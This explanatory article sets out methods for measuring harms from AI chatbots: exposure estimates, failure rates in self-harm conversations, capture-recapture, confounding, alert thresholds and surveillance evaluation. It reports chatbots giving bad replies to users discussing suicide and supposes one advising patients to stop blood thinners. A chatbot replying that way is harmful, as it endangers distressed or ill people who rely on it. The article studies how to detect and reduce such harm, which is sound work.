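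The relative errors in the two numbers combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the hospital estimate has a coefficient of variation of 18% and the survey estimate has one of 2%, the rate has one of √(0.18² + 0.02²), or 18.1%. The survey adds almost nothing to the error, so extra money should go to recruiting hospitals.

Dividing by a constant denominator can't correct a trend for changes in exposure. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues considered using the number of American adults online to measure exposure to such scams, but that number has stayed near 249 million since 2023, so dividing by it would leave the roughly 50% rise in complaints unchanged.

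### A trend built from public figures

For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had to build the exposure figure from scraps:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 |
| Share in the United States | About 18% |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic | Falling from about 75% to 60% |
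| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million in January 2024, 243 million in December 2025 |
| Users with a relevant conversation each week | 0.15% |
| Bad replies in those conversations | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |

For January 2024, 18% of 140 million is about 25 million, and dividing by 0.75 to include other chatbots gives 34 million. Of these, 0.15%, or about 51,000 a week, had a relevant conversation. Adding up the months gives 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Bad replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%, or 0.56 times its earlier level.

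The yearly totals do not show that the weekly number of bad replies rose and then fell. On the same figures, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024. If use grew steadily during 2025, the number reached about 150,000 a week in July, then dropped to 29,000 by December. That is slightly below the January 2024 level, although the total for 2025 was 1.7 times that for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a spike followed by a fall within a period.

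Using ChatGPT's 0.15% for every company in both years affects the totals more than the rate, because the same percentage multiplies both the conversations and the bad replies and cancels out of the rate. If 0.25% of users had such conversations in 2024, there would have been 4 million bad replies that year, and the apparent rise in harm would disappear.

The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If those chatbots handled a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 and still gave bad replies 60% of the time, the overall share of bad replies would be 42%, a fall of 30% instead of 44%. Companion apps could change the result more if they attract far more than their share of suicidal teenagers.

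The weakest step is using failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often in both years, there would be 240,000 and 400,000 bad replies, and the trend would be the same. But this assumes that ordinary and hard conversations improve in proportion. OpenAI's results for its October 2025 update allow a partial check. On self-harm, failures fell by 61% in the hard tests (from 23% to 9%), close to the 65% reduction that OpenAI estimated for real use. On psychosis and mania, they fell by 89% in the tests but only 65% in real use.

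The clinicians who reviewed replies for OpenAI also saw a smaller improvement. They found 52% fewer bad answers about self-harm from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, while a drop from 60% to 8% is a cut of 87%. A 52% cut would lower the share from 60% to 29%. If the share had been 29% from August onward, 2025 would have had about 5 million bad replies, and the rate would have fallen by about 29%. The rate still falls in each of these tests, but the size of the fall could easily be off by a third.

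Mengesha and colleagues classify a trend as escalating if exposure and the harm rate both rise, receding if both fall, mitigating if exposure rises while the rate falls, and concentrating if exposure falls while the rate rises. For the self-harm trend, they assigned weights of 58.6% to mitigating, 9.8% to escalating and 31.6% to unclassifiable.

The 58.6% looks like a probability but isn't quite one. The researchers assumed that each count of bad replies could be off by a factor of two and each count of conversations by a factor of 1.5, then simulated the results. Under those assumptions the plain probability of mitigating works out at about 82%, with 14% for escalating and 4% for a rate that barely changed. They then marked down the classifiable total to reflect doubt about the direction:

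**(0.82 − 0.14) × 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.14) ≈ 0.58**

This matches their figure apart from rounding. The factors are rough guesses. If the count of bad replies could be off by a factor of four, the weight for mitigating would drop to about 31%. The simulation also treats errors in the two counts as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both counts and cancel out of the rate, so the simulation overstates that part of the uncertainty.

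### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

Company figures don't exist for most harms, so analysts have to rely on incident lists. Abraham and colleagues tried to make AIID counts usable by correcting them for late reports, growth in use and media attention.

To correct for delay, they measured how long past incidents had taken to appear and scaled up the most recent months. If only 20% of a month's incidents normally appear by the end of that month, two entries become an estimated ten. A single extra report then adds five incidents to the estimate, and a month with no entries stays at zero.

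The correction also assumes that delays stay the same. Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day, and 97.7% appeared within four months, but before 2019 delays often lasted several years. Recent delays probably look shorter than they are, because an incident from 2025 that will surface in 2028 isn't in the data yet. Chatbot deaths that become public through a lawsuit can be missing from recent data for the same reason.

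The researchers measured exposure for cars in miles driven. Deepfakes have no such measure, so the researchers counted the "stars" that programmers use to bookmark eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, and halved the value of each star every two years. The stars indicate how much interest the tools attract, but not how many fakes people make with them.

Even a good measure of exposure can cover a different area from the incident count. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 driverless-car incidents while test cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. Some of those incidents happened in other states, so the rate is too high. Abraham and colleagues take the rate's decline over time as a sign that growth in driving accounts for the number of incidents, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

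They adjusted deepfake counts for attention with a regression, a statistical model that relates the monthly count to several factors at once:

**log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × time² + d × search interest + log(exposure)**

An increase of one standard deviation in search interest, as measured by Google Trends, was associated with 1.88 times as many recorded incidents. Under the model, attention would account for about nine of 19 incidents recorded in such a month. However, the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from 0.85 to 4.2 times as many incidents, so attention might have no effect.

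Harm may also increase search interest. If a chatbot update harms many people, newspapers cover it and searches rise. A model that removes all variation correlated with search interest then removes part of the real increase in harm, in the months when an analyst most needs to see it.

The researchers made no such adjustment for cars because they judged that bursts of coverage were too short to matter. But after Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, AIID incidents rose slightly over the next six months, while the collisions Cruise had to report to the state fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The same false rise could occur if a company withdrew a dangerous companion character after a scandal.

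None of these corrections can account for a kind of harm that never appears on the list. They work best when the chance of a case being recorded is steady, even if it is low. German and colleagues note that a system can miss most cases and still track a trend if it misses about the same share each year. Awareness of chatbot harm has probably grown too fast for that share to stay the same.

### Estimating the cases on neither list

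Capture-recapture, a method that biologists developed to count animals, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases neither contains. Suppose a press list has 200 cases, a court list has 150, and 30 appear on both. The press list therefore contains 30 of the 150 court cases, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all other cases, its 200 cases are a fifth of the total:

**estimated total = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000**

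The two lists together contain 320 different people, so about 680 are missing from both. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 700 to 1,300 for the total.

The method's weak point is its assumption that appearing on one list does not affect the chance of appearing on the other. Reporters read court filings, and families who have spoken to a reporter may find a lawyer more easily. Suppose the true total is 2,000 and the press list contains 10% of all cases. If lawsuits attracted no extra coverage, the press list would include 15 of the 150 court cases, and the formula would give 2,000. Because lawsuits do attract coverage, it includes 30, and the formula gives 1,000, half the true number.

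The estimate can also be too high. If people who call a crisis line are less likely to go to a hospital, the two sources will share fewer cases, which inflates the estimate. Poor matching has the same effect. If names were removed and an analyst recognized only 20 of the 30 shared cases, the estimate would be 1,500.

The AIID and the OECD monitor would make a particularly bad pair because they draw on much the same news. A hospital sample and a survey of users would be better, because going to the hospital doesn't put a patient in the survey. A third list lets analysts test for some kinds of dependence, but adding lists can't reveal cases that no source could record. When dependence almost certainly inflates the overlap, as with courts and newspapers, the estimate can still serve as a cautious minimum, and a minimum of 1,000 is more informative than one of 320.

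### Association and cause in a population

A reliable rate of self-harm among chatbot users doesn't show how much of that self-harm chatbots caused. Comparing users with non-users of the same age isn't enough, because distress itself leads people to chatbots.

Take a town of 100,000 in which 10,000 people are severely distressed. Each year 10% of them harm themselves, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Chatbots have no effect, but 40% of the distressed people confide in one and only 10% of the others do:

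| | People | Distressed | Cases of self-harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confide in a chatbot | 13,000 | 4,000 | 445 | 3.4% |
| Don't | 87,000 | 6,000 | 1,005 | 1.2% |

If distressed people are more likely to use a chatbot, users could harm themselves three times as often as non-users even if the chatbot has no effect. Comparing distressed users with distressed non-users would remove this difference, but only if researchers measured distress before people began to use the chatbot. If they measure it afterwards, and chatbots do increase distress, the comparison hides part of the harm.

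A sudden change to one chatbot allows a better comparison. Suppose that after an update, emergency visits for delusions among its users rise from 20 to 26 per 100,000, while visits among users of rival products rise from 15 to 17. Subtracting the rivals' increase leaves four extra visits per 100,000. This estimate assumes that without the update, visits would have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is doubtful if the update also attracted new users.

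A company could avoid self-selection by giving a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing how many in each half later need emergency treatment. If the usual rate were 20 per 10,000 users a year, the company would need about 176,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Large companies could easily find that many, but linking them to hospital records would be much harder. The trial would also measure only the effect of the safeguard, not the effect of chatbots as a whole.

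Chatbots may also prevent harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis must subtract the harm chatbots prevent from the harm they cause, just as an analysis of driverless cars should allow for crashes that human drivers would have had. Suppose a population would have 500 acts of self-harm a year without chatbots. If chatbots cause 50 more and prevent 80, the total falls to 470. Hospitals could at best identify the 50 that chatbots caused, because prevented acts don't lead to hospital visits.

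A lower total wouldn't make the 50 cases acceptable, especially if a safeguard could prevent them without losing the benefit to the other 80. Also, if most of the 50 were teenagers and most of the 80 were adults, a restriction for minors might help, while a general ban would do damage. A surveillance system should therefore publish its count of harms without presenting it as the net effect, which studies with a comparison group should estimate.

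### When to raise an alert

An alert is meant to get investigators to look at something now, so waiting for a causal study would defeat its purpose. One credible, detailed report of a new mechanism of harm should be enough to trigger an alert. Alerts about frequency need a numerical threshold, and a lower threshold misses fewer increases but produces more false alarms.

Suppose a system tracks six harms for five products and three age groups, which makes 90 series, and checks each one weekly. That is 4,680 checks a year, of which 20 coincide with a genuine rise. If the ordinary variation follows a bell curve, the results might be:

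| Alert when a count exceeds its average by | Genuine rises detected | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 16 | 106 | 13% |
| 3 standard deviations | 10 | 6 | About 60% |

In a framework for evaluating outbreak detection, CDC weighs speed against these two kinds of error and warns that investigating false alarms can be very expensive. The lower threshold makes sense if the first response to an alert is an hour of checking, and the higher one if the first response is a public warning. For harms with only a few cases a week, analysts should calculate thresholds from the exact probability of each count, because the bell curve fits small counts badly.

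A threshold designed for spikes will miss a slow rise. In Abraham and colleagues' adjusted series, the risk from deepfakes rose in March 2022 and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its average for 43 months, without reaching their outbreak threshold of two. Averaging several months reduces the noise, but even if months vary independently, a shift that small would take 22 months to reach two standard errors. Dependence on conversational AI could grow in the same way, so the system needs a separate rule for long averages, which will take many months to detect a small shift.

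Thresholds should be public before the data arrive, because someone who could set them afterwards could pick the ones that give the finding they want. When Abraham and colleagues varied the boundary between two of their phases for driverless cars, 26 of 128 months changed category at a single point.

After an alert, staff should first rule out an artifact. German and colleagues use the term "pseudo-outbreak" for a rise that the surveillance system has created. Staff should check whether hospitals began asking more patients about chatbots, whether a company changed its classifier, and whether one case was counted several times. They should then look for the same rise in a source that collects data differently. If the harm is severe and easy to fix, such as a chatbot giving out a disconnected crisis number, staff are justified in acting before the second source confirms the rise.

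### Breaks in a series

When a rate combines several sources, a change in any one of them can make earlier and later rates impossible to compare. Suppose a company replaces its count of weekly users, 800 million, with a count of monthly users, 1.1 billion. The rate falls by 27% even if the number of cases stays the same. *Evaluating Behavioral Health Surveillance Systems* (Azofeifa, Stroup and colleagues, 2018), which adapts CDC's criteria to mental health and drug use, stresses that a trend is meaningful only if the definitions of the rate's numerator and denominator stay fixed.

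Every published figure should list the versions of its case definition, classifier, sample and denominator. When one of these changes, the old and new versions should run in parallel for a period, as CPSC's two hospital samples did in 2024, so that analysts can estimate a conversion factor between them. The uncertainty interval around any comparison across the change should include the error in that factor. If the versions could not overlap, the graph should show two separate lines, and nobody should calculate a percentage change from one to the other.

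### What each source is for

Incident lists, lawsuits and doctors' case reports are useful for discovering harms. Samples of hospitals, people and conversations are useful for estimating how often those harms occur, and follow-back investigations for finding their causes. Studying a single harm may require all three types of source.

Suppose three news reports on the list describe people who stopped taking blood thinners on a chatbot's advice. The list only has to help an investigator notice the resemblance. Hospitals in the sample then start asking stroke patients whether they had stopped a medicine and who had advised it, to estimate how many such strokes occur. A company samples its conversations about blood thinners to find out how often users ask about stopping and how often the answer is dangerous. Interviewers visit randomly selected patients, read their conversations and ask what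 else influenced the decision. They may find that most patients had already stopped because of side effects and consulted the chatbot afterwards, in which case better answers would prevent few strokes.

The sources will sometimes show different trends. If news reports triple while the hospital rate stays level, and hospitals have kept asking the same share of patients about conversational AI, the most likely explanation is increased press attention. If dangerous replies fall by half but hospital cases don't, the replies may not have been causing many of the injuries, or users may have moved to another product. These differences need investigating, and averaging the trends would hide them.

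### Judging the system

CDC's guidelines judge a surveillance system by its usefulness and by nine attributes, to which Azofeifa and colleagues add population coverage and the ability to handle electronic data. For chatbot harm, most of these translate into something an evaluator can measure:

| Criterion | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases found, using interviews with patients whose records mention no chatbot |
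| Predictive value | Share of recorded cases that an independent review confirms |
| Representativeness | Whether recorded cases resemble all cases in age, product and type of harm |
| Population coverage | Which groups have no chance of being recorded |
| Data quality | Share of records in which the question about chatbots is blank |
| Timeliness | Days from the harm to a usable estimate |
| Acceptability | Share of hospitals, respondents and companies that take part |
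| Simplicity | Number of steps and organizations between a patient and a published figure |
| Flexibility | Time needed to add a new product or harm |
| Stability | Length of interruptions, and whether funding is secure |
| Electronic data handling | Whether sources can exchange records securely in a common format |

Sensitivity is the hardest to measure, because no test can confirm whether someone had suicidal thoughts. Azofeifa and colleagues suggest substitutes, including capture-recapture, follow-up studies and asking about the same thing in more than one way. They also note that many emergency departments test only some injured patients for alcohol, so the results may not represent alcohol's role in injuries generally. Much the same problem arises when patients aren't asked about chatbots.

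Gaps in coverage can also distort a combined rate. Household surveys leave out prisoners, many homeless people and patients in long-term hospitals, but some of these people turn up in emergency departments. The rate's numerator would then include their injuries, but its denominator would leave out their chatbot use.

No surveillance system will do well on everything. Searching more records finds more cases, but it takes longer and usually produces more false positives. How fast a system needs to be depends on the response it supports. German and colleagues describe a system for *Shigella*, a contagious gut infection, in which cases were typically reported 11 days after symptoms began. By then, the patient could have infected others, who could have passed it on. An 11-day delay would be excellent for a yearly estimate of dependence, but far too long for catching a faulty update that reaches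 a billion people in an afternoon.

Finally, a surveillance system should be judged by whether anyone acts on its results. In 1983, health workers in Kentucky began asking for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. This cost about $4,300 and found nine extra cases, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more. Those running a surveillance system for chatbots could similarly record which safeguards, warnings or withdrawals resulted from its data, and what they cost. German and colleagues advise caution before closing even a disappointing system, because restarting one can cost far more than maintaining it.
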